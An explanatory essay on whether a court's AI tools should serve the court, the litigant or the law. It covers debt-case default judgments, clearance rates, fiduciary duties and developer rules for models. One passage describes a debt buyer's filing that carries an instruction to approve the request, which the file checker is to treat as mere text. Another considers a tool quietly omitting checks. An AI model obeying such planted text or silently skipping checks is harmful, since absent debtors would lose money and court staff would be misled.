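# Whose interests an AI system used by a court should serve when the court and the litigants want different things

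## Courts, litigants and the AI tools between them

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools now answer questions from the public on court websites, help judges draft rulings, and check filings against the law. A court that installs such a tool usually wants to get through its cases, while a litigant wants somebody to look properly at the facts. One tool can often do both, but when it cannot, whoever designs or instructs it has to decide whose interests it should serve.

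Debt cases in Los Angeles show how a court's interests can conflict with a litigant's. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, sends its staff as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff because the defendant did not respond, and only 6% of defendants in this court's debt cases respond. A staff attorney has an average of four minutes per request to verify over a dozen legal requirements, including that the plaintiff owns the debt and sued within four years of the last payment. The court has good reason to want the requests processed quickly, since each extra minute per request would add 500 hours of work a year at that volume. A debtor who never responded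 would benefit from a slower review, because a missing document or an expired claim could defeat the suit and nobody but the reviewer will point it out.

### How courts count cases

The usual measure of whether a court is keeping up is its clearance rate, the number of cases it closes in a period as a percentage of the number filed. If parties file 10,000 cases in a year and the court closes 9,500, the clearance rate is 95% and the backlog grows by 500. After four years at that pace, 2,000 more cases are waiting. To work off the first year's 500 in the following year, the court would have to close 10,500 cases against 10,000 new ones, a rate of 105%. *Clearance Rates* (2023), a National Center for State Courts guide for American trial courts, therefore sets a goal of 100% or higher. It adds that a rate of 98% may be a court's best in five years, but its caseload will still have grown.

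The rate depends only on how many cases are filed and how many the court disposes of in a given time. A dismissal, a guilty plea and a ten-day trial each count as one closure. In the National Center's worked example, 92 of the 913 outgoing cases had only moved to inactive status, which means the court will do nothing more until some event revives them.

Texas law requires the state to publish a clearance rate for each court every year. *Clearance Rates Defined* (2025), from the Texas Office of Court Administration, explains that the state's regional presiding judges have set a benchmark of 90% and will look at whether courts below it need more resources. This is a fairly mild use of the rate, which the office calls "only one of several measures". In fiscal 2025, 92% of district and county courts were above the benchmark, according to the office's *Data & Research Newsletter* (2025).

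A court can have a high clearance rate without holding any trials. In October 2025, the 194th District Court, one of Dallas County's criminal courts, received 190 cases and disposed of 245, a clearance rate of about 129% (Dallas County, 2025). It accepted 150 guilty pleas and tried nobody. In the same month, the county's Criminal District Court No. 3 received 567 cases and disposed of 293, a rate of about 52%. The 194th did better on backlog, but the figures don't measure how closely either court looked at the evidence.

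### Default judgments and plea bargains

One common way to close a case quickly is the default judgment, which *Effects of Debt Lawsuits on Civil Courts—and Consumers—Obscured by Lack of Data* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2020) describes as an automatic ruling that does not rest on the facts. Pew found that courts had issued default judgments in more than 70% of debt lawsuits in the places that kept data. In Massachusetts, the figure was 56% of debt cases in 2025, according to GBH (2026). Creditors filed up to 4.7 million debt lawsuits in the United States in 2022, according to *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (Pew, 2025).

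A defendant's failure to respond to a debt lawsuit is weak evidence that they owe the money. Debtors sometimes do not know they have been sued, according to The Journalist's Resource. Many plaintiffs are debt buyers, firms that purchase old debts from the original lender, so even a person who reads the summons may not recognise the name on it. Fewer than 4% of people sued for debt have a lawyer, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026). It also describes a woman in Michigan who lost a quarter of her wages for more than eight weeks over a five-year-old utility bill she did not know she owed.

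In criminal courts, the quick way to end a case is a plea bargain, in which a defendant pleads guilty in return for a lesser charge or sentence. Of the 66,662 federal cases in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime* for fiscal 2025, 97.7% ended in a guilty plea and 2.3% went to trial. Even in murder cases, about three in four defendants pleaded guilty. The count covers only cases that reached sentencing, which excludes acquittals and dismissals, and a defendant can plead guilty without a bargain, but trials are clearly rare. GBH (2023) reported that an American Bar Association task force, which included prosecutors, judges and defence lawyers, criticised plea bargaining for putting efficiency above fairness and cited "substantial evidence" that innocent people plead guilty under pressure.

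### Legal information and legal advice

Courts have long allowed their staff to give legal information but not legal advice, which limits how far staff may go in helping one side, and they now apply the same rule to AI. Giving information means explaining rules and procedure to anyone, while giving advice means telling a particular person what to do in their case. *Court Chatbots* (Souza and Zarnow, 2024) compares information to the rules of a game and advice to how to win it. *National Scan of Safe Harbor Policies* (Vazquez and Zarnow, 2024) counts applying the law to an individual's circumstances as advice, which includes predicting how the case will turn out. In most of the United States only licensed lawyers may give such advice, although Utah, Arizona and Alaska let trained nonlawyers do some of this work.

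The line between legal information and legal advice can be strict in practice. *Giving Legal Advice Versus Providing Legal Information* (Mann and Calhoun, 2025), a training course for court staff in Arkansas, classes calculating a filing deadline as advice. Referring someone to the law library to find the rule that sets the deadline is information. A clerk may explain how to ask for a new hearing date, but may not add that the judge will probably agree if the person mentions having to work.

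Mann and Calhoun give two reasons for this caution. Court staff have no legal training and might damage a case by making a mistake, and a court has to stay neutral between the parties. A capable AI model weakens the first reason but not the second, since a court that coached one side would be taking part in the dispute it is supposed to decide. But Vazquez and Zarnow link broad bans on advice to missed deadlines and wrongly completed forms among self-represented litigants, who have no lawyer. A chatbot that kept to the Arkansas line could tell a debtor in Los Angeles how to answer a lawsuit, but not that the lawsuit appears to have been filed too late, which is probably more useful to know.

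The National Center for State Courts keeps the same distinction in its newer guidance, *How to talk to your court users about AI*. Staff may help people correct draft court papers, including when AI is involved, as long as they follow the local policy on information and advice.

### Who deploys the tool, who uses it and whom it affects

The deployer is the institution that installs an AI tool and sets its instructions. The user is the person who types to the tool or reads its output, and may be a judge, a clerk, a lawyer or a litigant. An affected party is a person whose case the output bears on, whether or not they use the tool.

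The word "deployer" comes from European law. The EU's AI Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system "under its authority" (European Commission, *Article 3*). According to the Act's preamble, this use may affect other people (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 13 Deployer*). AI developers more often say "operator", which is confusing because in the Act that word also covers developers, importers and distributors.

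*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, distinguishes "principals" from other people. Operators and users are principals, so the model should act on their behalf and give weight to their instructions. Other people do not instruct the model, but it should still take their interests into account. These roles depend on a person's place in the conversation, regardless of what kind of person or body holds them. A judge who types into a drafting aid is therefore a user, and so is a debtor who types into the court's public chatbot. When a clerk runs the debtor's file through a checker, the debtor is neither a user nor an operator.

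The table sets out the usual arrangement for five kinds of tool.

| Tool | Deployer | User | Affected parties | Is the litigant the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Court or clerk's office | Member of the public, often a self-represented litigant | The person asking and the other side in the case | Often, but only the one who asks |
| Judge's drafting aid | Court or court system | Judge or law clerk | All parties to the case | No |
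| File checker | Court | Staff attorney, clerk or judge | Plaintiff and defendant | No |
| Legal-aid or defender tool | Legal-aid organisation or public defender's office | Lawyer or caseworker, sometimes the client | The client and the opposing party | Sometimes |
| Prosecutor's tool | Prosecutor's office | Prosecutor or staff | Defendant, victim and witnesses | No |

The easiest tools to find are the chatbots that litigants use themselves. Souza and Zarnow describe one that the Law Center for Better Housing built for tenants in Chicago, which helps them learn their rights and write to their landlords. *AI Tools, Self-Represented Litigants, and the Future of Access to Justice*, from the Cyberjustice Laboratory, contrasts purpose-built tools, such as a probate chatbot in Alaska, with general systems like ChatGPT, which do not reflect a local court's rules. No court or legal-aid office takes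 responsibility for the answers a general system gives a litigant.

Much of the other use of AI in court cases happens out of the litigant's sight. Canada's Office of the Commissioner for Federal Judicial Affairs tells the public that a court might use AI for scheduling, for unofficial transcripts and to help its staff find information, and that a party's own lawyer might use it too. The file checker that Worledge and colleagues designed with the Los Angeles court reads papers about debtors and reports to court staff. A debtor who has not answered the lawsuit will not be there to correct a mistake. The users of such tools work for the court, so a tool instructed to help its user helps them, and litigants can benefit only through their work.

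### Why the court and the litigant are not simply opposed

Delay also hurts litigants, which is one reason real cases are less tidy than the contrast so far between a court that wants speed and a litigant who wants care. In England and Wales, the Crown Court, which tries the more serious crimes, had 80,061 open cases at the end of March 2026. More than 22,000 had been pending for over a year, including over 5,000 that concerned sexual offences, according to Solicitors Journal's *Court backlog figures show ongoing challenges*. The magistrates' courts, which handle lesser offences, had 380,230 open cases on 30 June 2026, up from 223,577 at the end of 2019, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026). The Ministry's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026) shows that new cases outnumbered disposals in both the Crown Court and the magistrates' courts throughout 2025. In *Mounting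 court backlogs continue to deny fair justice for all* (2026), the president of the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, spoke of "extraordinary burdens on victims, witnesses and defendants".

The British government had planned to replace some jury trials with trials by a judge alone to shorten the queue, but had dropped the plan by October 2026. The Justice Secretary, Alex Norris, also cited speed as a reason for dropping it, saying that the change would have been complicated and slowed the other reforms (Lithgow, 2026, *Court backlogs will still fall despite jury trials U-turn, Alex Norris says*).

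Some courts argue that their speed serves litigants. Collin County (2026), in Texas, advertises the fastest disposals in the state, with an average of five months and six days per case, and says that quick disposal leaves more time for each case "if necessary". Time saved on uncontested matters can go to contested ones, but the argument holds only if judges use it that way, and a clearance rate cannot show whether they do. Collin County's courts tried 157 cases in a year when parties filed 31,750.

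Litigants also want different things from one another. If the debt buyer in Los Angeles has a sound claim, every week of checking delays money it is owed. A defendant in jail awaiting trial may want an early date, while one free on bail may be content to wait even if the victim is not. An instruction to "serve the litigants" is therefore workable only if it means giving them something they can all claim, such as an accurate reading of the file.

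The court has duties beyond its target. Section 1788.60 of the California Civil Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, requires a debt buyer to support its claim with business records under a sworn declaration. If it has not done so, "the court shall not enter a default judgment", even if the debtor never replied. The rule has applied since 2014, yet California Courts noted in a later proposal that the state's general form for requesting a default judgment did not refer to it. Pew's 2026 article cites research from California, Connecticut and Minnesota suggesting that courts with such duties may not be examining the papers thoroughly.

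A tool that flagged the missing records would serve the debtor and help the court apply the law. It need not lower the clearance rate, because the California statute allows the judge to dismiss a suit that lacks the records, and a dismissal closes a case just as a judgment for the creditor does. The target does discourage the court from spending time checking for the records, and from sending papers back for correction and having to read them again.

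## Four answers to whom the assistant should serve

A court has both a target to meet and a law to apply, so an instruction to "serve the court" can mean two different things. An AI tool could serve its deployer, the court, because courts hold lawful authority and answer for their errors. It could serve the litigant, as a lawyer serves a client. It could serve the legal purpose of courts, which is to decide cases fairly, even when that conflicts with the court's target. Or it could serve the deployer within limits that protect users and affected parties, which is roughly what the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models.

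In a hypothetical case, a debt buyer sues a woman in Los Angeles for $3,000 over an old credit card debt, five years after her last payment. The time limit for suing is four years, so the claim has expired, but she never responds and the debt buyer asks for a default judgment. A staff attorney has about four minutes to review the request, with help from an AI file checker.

### Serving the deployer

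Judges get their power from constitutions and statutes, and a litigant who thinks a judge made a mistake can appeal. There is no comparable way to challenge a language model whose training leads it to favour debtors more than the court intended. On this view, the court should decide how much checking a default judgment needs, and the tool should do the checking the court assigns it.

OpenAI defends a general version of this view in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It wants its models to follow a "chain of command", a ranking of whose instructions take priority, even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI writes, it would be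 "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The worry is greater in a court, where a software company would in effect be changing how a state decides its debt cases.

Accountability supports the same conclusion. Anthropic generally gives the operator (its word for the deployer) more trust than the user, citing their roles and "their level of responsibility and accountability". Operators must accept Anthropic's usage policies, and by doing so take on responsibility for appropriate use of the model on their platforms. A court that installs a file checker is in a similar position because it must answer for the judgments that follow.

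Some evidence also suggests that a developer's interests can affect its models' answers. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompts, and scored how favourably the models discussed each company. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own developer more favourably than they discussed the other companies, but the study found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. For xAI the effect was 0.15, on a scale where 1 would mean a model that always defended its developer and never defended anyone else. The experiment did not involve courts, but it took a large statistical test to detect a bias that people would not notice in ordinary conversations, and a court would probably not notice it either. This is a reason not to let the developer decide how cases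 should go.

Courts mostly answer for errors when somebody complains, which weakens the argument from accountability. The woman in the example has not responded to the lawsuit and may not know that it exists, so she is unlikely to appeal.

The debtor also cannot take her case to a rival court. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version that applied until October 2026, gave businesses that build on the company's models broad latitude over their users, on the assumption that those which imposed overly restrictive rules "will be less competitive in an open market". That may be a reasonable assumption about shopping assistants, but not about an assistant used by a court.

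Someone who favours the deployer can reply that the remedy for a careless court is an appeal, a better statute or different judges. California's legislature, for example, specified when courts must refuse a debt buyer a default judgment. This is a good reply to anyone who wants AI developers to reform the courts, but a weaker defence of obeying whoever configures the tool, because a court consists of several people with different jobs. An administrator may set up the file checker to reduce the backlog, but the power to enter the judgment belongs to the judge. If the administrator's settings keep the expired claim off the judge's screen, obeying the deployer undermines the judge's authority, which was supposed to be the reason for obeying.

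### Serving the litigant as a fiduciary

A fiduciary, such as a lawyer, doctor or trustee, has a legal duty to act loyally in someone else's interest. Fiduciaries know far more than the people who depend on them and could exploit that advantage, so the law forbids them to profit at those people's expense.

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that conversational AI should meet the same standard. Companies design these systems to seem like attentive advisers, and people confide in them as a result, but the law does not currently impose a fiduciary duty towards the user. Under Erickson's proposal, the system would act in the user's best interest, disclose conflicts of interest and keep the user's information private. For instance, a platform that had taken money from payday lenders would have to say so when a user asked about small-business loans. If a conflict was harmful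 enough, the system might have to decline to answer.

One objection is that software is a tool, and people don't expect tools to be loyal. Erickson replies that these systems, unlike ordinary tools, present themselves as advisers, and that in any case the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy them. Another objection is that the standard is impractical. Erickson answers that law firms and medical practices could have made the same complaint, yet they manage to comply. A third is that a loyal assistant would be overbearing. Erickson would let it give information that might harm the user, such as advice on vaping, with a warning, and refuse only illegal or highly unethical requests.

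*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) sets out the underlying argument in more detail, starting from the relationship between the user and the assistant's developer. The developer controls how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and what its training rewards. Users cannot inspect or protect themselves against any of this, and over months of use they come to rely on the developer's judgment.

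On Lange's account, control, vulnerability and reliance make somebody a fiduciary only when there is also an undertaking. This means that somebody commits, in words or through their conduct, to work for another person's benefit, and that person has good reason to depend on the commitment. Employers, for example, have a great deal of discretion over their employees' welfare but are not their fiduciaries. A developer can make such a commitment by designing an assistant that seems to be on the user's side, and fiduciary law will typically hold the developer to it even if the terms of service deny it. The undertaking is stronger if the assistant is built for sensitive advice, if it invites people to disclose a lot about themselves, and if they use it for a long time.

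Four duties then follow:

- **Loyalty:** the developer must not put its own interests, or a third party's, above the user's.
- **Care:** it must use competent and informed judgment, which includes finding out about harms it is able to detect.
- **Good faith:** it must use its control for purposes that fit the relationship and the user's reasonable expectations.
- **Candour:** it must tell users the facts they need to protect themselves, including later changes to the system.

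According to Lange, a conflict of interest breaches the duty of loyalty whether or not it harms anyone. In Lange's example, a trustee invests the trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits. She has breached her duty even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a decision made without that temptation. Similarly, a developer that earns more when people keep chatting, and also controls how the assistant talks to them, has a conflict before any user comes to harm. Improving the assistant's answers does not remove the conflict, because the developer will make its next decision under the same temptation.

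Lange takes a three-stage remedy from fiduciary law. The fiduciary must eliminate the conflict if it can. If it cannot, it must neutralise the conflict so that it no longer affects the fiduciary's judgment, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour and letting outsiders review the training. If neither is possible, it must stop the activity.

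This reasoning can extend to courts because Lange assigns the duties to whoever holds the relevant control, even if that is not the company that built the model. A court might adjust its public chatbot until fewer people ask for hearings. The court has an interest in fewer hearings, it controls the answers, and the people asking cannot see the instructions. If the chatbot had undertaken to act for them, the adjustment would be a breach of loyalty even if every answer so far had been correct. A critic would not have to find a debtor who lost her case because of it, which is an advantage because the people harmed by bad court procedure are often hard to find.

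A court's chatbot, though, probably doesn't make such an undertaking. Somebody who asks it one question about a form relies on it much less than somebody who has confided in an assistant for months. Lange's argument also covers only people who use an assistant voluntarily, and leaves open whether it applies in institutional settings where people have little choice. Above all, a court promises to be impartial, which is hard to reconcile with promising loyalty to one party.

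Loyalty to the user is difficult when both sides ask for help. Suppose the woman in Los Angeles does respond, and she and an employee of the debt buyer use the same court chatbot. A loyal adviser would tell her that the claim has expired and help her say so, but would suggest that the debt buyer look for a more recent payment. If she then mentions that she did send $20 two years ago, the chatbot cannot be loyal to both, because it would have to keep this confidential for her and pass it on to the debt buyer. Lange recognises that some users' interests cannot be served at the same time, and leaves the problem for later work.

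Under the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, a human lawyer may not represent two clients when one is suing the other in the same litigation, even if both agree. Lange's three stages lead to much the same conclusion. The court could eliminate the conflict by arranging a separate assistant for each side, preferably run by somebody else. These could even be two copies of one model, since Anthropic already envisages one instance of its Claude model negotiating for a person against another instance that acts for somebody else. Or the court could stop giving tailored advice and offer both sides the same general information, which is the rule court clerks already follow. The fiduciary view therefore fits a legal-aid organisation's assistant well but changes little about a court's own.

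Separate assistants would not help the many defendants who never respond. Few defendants in Los Angeles debt cases do, so a debt buyer's assistant might work on thousands of cases in which the defendant never used one. Plaintiffs would therefore probably gain the most if every assistant were loyal to its user. Supporters of the fiduciary view can answer that this is an argument for reaching more defendants, and that a free and loyal assistant would be a large improvement for people who almost never have a lawyer. Both points are fair, but someone would still have to read the files of defendants who don't respond.

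### Serving the court's legal purpose

The law gives courts their power so that they can settle disputes fairly, and clearance rates are a way of managing that work. An AI tool that serves fair settlement should read a file the same way whether or not the court is behind on its target. It should also read the file the same way if the debtor is absent, because the court is supposed to apply the law to her case even if she never asks it to.

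"Fairness" is a vague instruction for a piece of software. American constitutional law offers something more definite in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court decision of 1976. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing medical reports and a questionnaire, and he argued that he was entitled to a hearing first. The Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without "due process of law", so the Court had to decide how much process was due. It weighed three factors:

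1. The private interest at stake.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive the person of it, and the probable value of additional safeguards.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost. The Court thought that medical reports were a fairly reliable basis for the decision, that he could have a full hearing later and recover any missed payments, and that earlier hearings for everyone would be expensive.

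The same factors apply to the $3,000 debt. The woman's private interest is in the money and in how a creditor may collect it, since a judgment can lead to deductions from her wages. The risk of error is considerable because nobody is contesting the claim and the attorney has little time to check it. As an additional safeguard, the file checker would compare the date of the last payment with the date of the lawsuit, and the attorney would spend one more minute on the result.

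The government has an interest in avoiding that extra minute on every request the court receives. The debt buyer's interest counts too. In *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), where a man suing over an alleged assault had obtained a claim on the defendant's home before trial, the Supreme Court treated the plaintiff's interest as central to the third factor. That interest is slight here, because a minute's delay barely affects a creditor with a sound claim, and a creditor with an expired claim has no good reason to want the date overlooked.

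Assuming an hour of the attorney's time costs $100, the extra minute costs about $1.67. Counting only the amount of the debt, the check is worth making even if it prevents only one wrongful $3,000 judgment in roughly every 1,800 requests. An AI tool that does most of the reading can lower the cost further, which should lead courts to do more checking.

For a debt of $150, however, the same minute would have to prevent one wrongful judgment in every 90 requests. This illustrates the main objection to *Mathews*, that it allows cost to outweigh a person's rights. The smaller the sum, the less protection the calculation supports, although $150 may matter more to a poor debtor than $3,000 does to somebody else. The Supreme Court does not weigh these interests in dollars, and it looks at whole classes of cases instead of individual ones. But the majority in *Mathews* accepted that the cost of a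 further safeguard may at some point exceed its benefit. Justice William Brennan noted in his dissent that after the benefits stopped, the Eldridges lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the parents and children had to sleep in one bed.

In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication in Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued more broadly that the Court had concentrated on the social costs and benefits of accurate decisions and neglected other values, such as dignity and equality. A person may reasonably want a hearing even if it will not change the result. Applying the test to an AI tool poses a further danger, because a court behind on its cases could call its target for clearing cases a "government interest" and use the third factor to excuse the haste that the test was supposed to limit.

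The best reply is that *Mathews* sets a minimum. Legislatures can require more, and a court may not weigh a statutory requirement against its workload. The California rule on debt buyers' records, for example, applies whatever the size of the debt. A tool that served the court's legal purpose would treat such rules as fixed and weigh workload only on questions the law leaves open, such as whether to spend another minute on a doubtful signature.

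OpenAI's worry about models that judge for themselves applies here too. If a tool can follow the court's purpose against the court's instructions, somebody has to decide what that purpose requires, and that might be the developer. Much of this worry disappears if the tool only reports what it finds. A file checker that marks the claim as apparently expired has not decided the case, and the judge can disagree with it. The hard cases are those where the court has told the tool not to report something.

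### Serving the deployer within limits

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to describe when a model should stop following the deployer, Anthropic in its constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI in its Model Spec. Neither company wrote its rules specifically for courts, but the rules would shape how a court tool built on either company's models behaves.

Anthropic tells Claude to treat an operator's messages like those of "a relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted manager or employer". Claude should follow even a strange restriction if it plausibly has a legitimate business reason. For example, an airline might forbid its assistant to discuss the weather so that customers do not mistake its remarks for a forecast of delays. Operators get less benefit of the doubt the more harmful their instructions could be.

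If the operator and the user want different things, Claude should generally side with the operator unless that would mean actively harming users, deceiving them, withholding information in ways that damage their interests, keeping them from help they urgently need, or significantly harming third parties. An operator may limit what Claude does for users but may not use Claude to "actively work against the very users it's interacting with". Whatever the operator says, Claude should by default be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look for help elsewhere.

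A court would have an obvious reason to forbid its chatbot to give legal advice. If the woman in Los Angeles asked whether the lawsuit was too late, the chatbot could follow Anthropic's rules by replying that it could not assess her case but that a legal-aid office might be able to. It could not tell her that she had no defence. It is less clear what the chatbot should do if she doesn't ask. Silence about the time limit is a restriction on help, which the rules allow, but it also withholds information in a way that could cost her $3,000. The chatbot could avoid most of the problem, without favouring either side, by giving general information about time limits to anyone who says they have been sued.

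OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgment for "situations their instructions don't explicitly address", while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers (the businesses that build on its models) direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A court that built on OpenAI's models would be a developer. Care includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected, including those who don't use the model themselves.

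The older version explicitly ranked OpenAI's own fixed rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. It gave no authority by default to quoted text or to documents that the model retrieved with a tool. This matters for a file checker, which reads papers written by one of the parties. An instruction in the debt buyer's filing to approve the request would count only as text the model had read, and the model would have no reason to follow it. Anthropic has a similar rule.

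In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, so the older ranking is probably still a fair guide. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have answers too obvious to teach a model how to handle difficult cases. A conflict between a court and a litigant is probably one of those cases.

Anthropic and OpenAI both rank the deployer above the user, and both hold that third parties have interests but cannot give instructions. Anthropic is more specific about what a deployer may not do to a user. OpenAI has relied more on ranked instructions and a small set of fixed rules, although the values it added in October bring it closer to Anthropic's approach.

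Both sets of rules share a weakness, which is that they were written mostly with businesses in mind. Anthropic tells Claude to consider whether an instruction makes sense for a "legitimately operating business", and a business that wants to get through its customers quickly is legitimate. A court is different because people cannot leave, and its decisions bind them even if they never took part. It is also unclear whether a wrongful $3,000 judgment is a "significant harm", since a sum that may look small to the company may be several weeks' wages for the debtor.

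The limits become clearer if the model reads them together with the law that governs the court. Even a busy court has no legitimate reason to tell the model to disregard a condition that the legislature has imposed. This approach borrows from the view that the tool should serve the court's legal purpose, and without it the rules depend too much on the model's judgment of how bad a harm is. Both companies have published their rules, so a court can read them before it buys and choose another supplier if it does not accept them, which helps answer the objection that a private company wrote the limits.

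### When the litigant is not the user

The woman in Los Angeles never uses the file checker, so a tool that is loyal to its user is loyal to the staff attorney. Lange's duties protect users, and nothing in the argument extends those duties to the people in the attorney's files. A tool that simply obeys the deployer will mention the expired claim only if the court has asked about dates. A tool that serves the court's legal purpose should mention the claim whether or not the court has asked.

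Under Anthropic's rules, the debtor is a third party, so Claude should consider the debtor's interests but does not act on the debtor's behalf. Anthropic gives the example of a negotiation, in which Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side "without representing their interests". This seems like fairly weak protection for somebody about to lose $3,000.

The attorney's goals protect the debtor better. Anthropic asks Claude to consider the goal behind a request. For example, if a programmer asks it to fix one bug, it should point out any others it notices. An attorney who reviews a default judgment presumably wants the judgment to be lawful, so pointing out the expired claim is part of doing the job well and doesn't require taking the debtor's side. OpenAI's new rules should lead to the same result, because care also means following professional norms and doing reliable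 work.

This fails if the court tells the file checker to leave out dates to save time. There might be a good reason, such as a colleague who checks the dates separately, but the model may have no way to confirm it. As OpenAI points out, a model rarely has information about safeguards outside the conversation. It can follow the instruction and still state in its report that it has not checked the dates, so that the attorney does not mistake its silence for approval. Anthropic says it does not want Claude to give watered-down help with a task without explanation.

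How much a tool should do for an absent litigant also depends on who deploys it. A court owes both parties a fair reading of the file, while a legal-aid organisation representing a tenant owes the landlord honesty but has no duty to improve the landlord's case. Prosecutors fall in between because they argue against the defendant, but *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) held that the Constitution requires them to hand over important evidence in the defendant's favour. If a prosecutor's AI tool finds such evidence and leaves it out of a summary, it has failed the prosecutor as well as the defendant.

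## What case targets do to judges' decisions

If case targets lead judges to make worse decisions, an AI tool has less reason to defer to a court that wants cases closed quickly. Researchers have studied judges under deadlines, quotas and changing workloads in several countries. Targets usually make courts faster. Some of the faster rulings seem to be worse, but researchers found no loss of quality in at least one court that sped up.

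### A judge with two tasks

In an appendix to *Nudges for Judges* (2021), the legal scholar Jonathan Petkun describes a judge who divides effort between two activities. One, such as holding a conference with the parties before trial, moves the case along. The other, such as giving the parties more time to gather evidence, makes the result fairer. Each additional unit of effort is harder on the judge than the last.

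The judge's superiors can measure speed with a calendar. They cannot easily measure fairness, because that usually takes an appeal, which is expensive and can itself go wrong. The judge's chance of promotion therefore depends only on speed:

p = p̄ + b·x₁ + noise

Here x₁ is the speed that superiors observe, p̄ is the chance of promotion apart from speed, and b is the strength of the reward. A new quota or a public list of late cases raises b.

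The judge works on speed until a little more would cost as much as the reward is worth. Fairness earns no reward, so the judge works on it only as long as doing so costs nothing. Petkun assumes that some careful work is costless in this sense, since otherwise the judge would do none. The model also assumes that the two activities are substitutes, meaning that more effort on one makes the other more costly. Two results follow, in which the asterisk marks the judge's best choice:

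da₁\*/db > 0 and da₂\*/db < 0

A stronger reward for speed leads the judge to put more effort into speed and less into fairness. This can happen even if the judge cares about fairness as much as before, because effort spent on fairness now means giving up a larger reward for speed.

The assumption that the activities are substitutes does most of the work. The judge stops adding care at the point where its extra cost is zero, and differentiating that condition gives:

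da₂\*/db = −(c₁₂ / c₂₂) × da₁\*/db

c₁₂ measures how much harder extra care becomes as the judge puts more effort into speed, and c₂₂ measures how much harder it becomes as the judge takes more care. If c₁₂ is half of c₂₂, each extra unit of effort on speed removes half a unit of care. If c₁₂ is zero, rewarding speed makes the judge faster without changing fairness. If it is negative, perhaps because a well-organised file is both quicker to read and easier to judge correctly, rewarding speed also makes decisions fairer. The model cannot be used to tell which of these cases describes a real court.

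Petkun extends the model to judges who procrastinate. The judge can work on a ruling in two periods, with a deadline between them. If the penalty for lateness is large enough, the judge finishes in the first period but cannot improve the ruling afterward. In the extended model, total effort on the ruling either falls or stays the same.

### A public list of late cases

American federal judges are a hard test for this theory because they have jobs for life and Congress cannot cut their pay. Since the 1990s, the federal courts have had to publish a list twice a year of each judge's cases that are more than three years old and motions (requests for a ruling during a case) that have waited more than six months. Nobody fines or dismisses a judge for appearing on this "six-month list".

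*The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability* (De Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman, 2020) examined all federal civil cases from 1980 to 2017 and a hand-coded sample of motions. Judges closed substantially more cases and decided more motions in the week before the courts compiled the six-month list. The average motion took 10 to 30 days less, but motions with the least pressing deadlines took longer. This suggests that judges partly rearranged their work instead of getting through more of it. The study found only "suggestive evidence" that judges also made more errors.

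Petkun (2026), in *Non-Monetary Incentives and Bureaucratic Performance*, isolates the effect more sharply by using filing dates, which determine whether a motion can appear on the next list. A judge has about seven months before a motion filed just before a cut-off could be listed, and about thirteen months if it is filed just after. The motions are otherwise much alike, so a difference in how judges treat them probably comes from the list. Judges resolved the matters most exposed to the list about 14% faster than the least exposed, and higher courts were more likely to reverse decisions on the exposed ones.

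Petkun's appendix to an earlier draft, *Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance* (2025), gives more detail on motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide a case without a trial. When judges had six more months before the deadline, motions took about 0.8 months longer, compared with an average of 5.4 months. Judges granted and denied the same share of motions, and parties appealed at the same rate. But higher courts upheld about four percentage points more of the appealed rulings when judges had the later deadline.

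The evidence on speed is stronger than the evidence on quality. The four-point difference in upheld rulings doesn't appear among motions filed within a week of the cut-off, and is statistically clear only when the window is widened to about three weeks. Prisoners' rights cases were also two points less common after the cut-off, so the two groups were not identical. But Petkun found no such difference in upheld rulings when repeating the test with false cut-off dates.

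The list does not save much time overall. The 14% figure compares the motions most affected by the deadline with those least affected. To measure the total effect, Petkun estimated how long motions would have taken without the list, based on those with the most distant deadlines. By that estimate, the list saved about 4% of the time across all motions. Delays later in the same cases also offset some of the time judges saved on the most affected motions.

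### Monthly quotas in Croatia

Croatian judges face more serious consequences for missing their targets. Each year the Ministry of Justice assigns points to every type of case and sets the number of points a judge must earn, which for a municipal civil judge equals about 165 standard cases. The head of each court checks progress every month. A judge who falls behind gets a written warning, and one who repeatedly fails to reach 80% of the target can lose the job. Exceeding the target helps with promotion.

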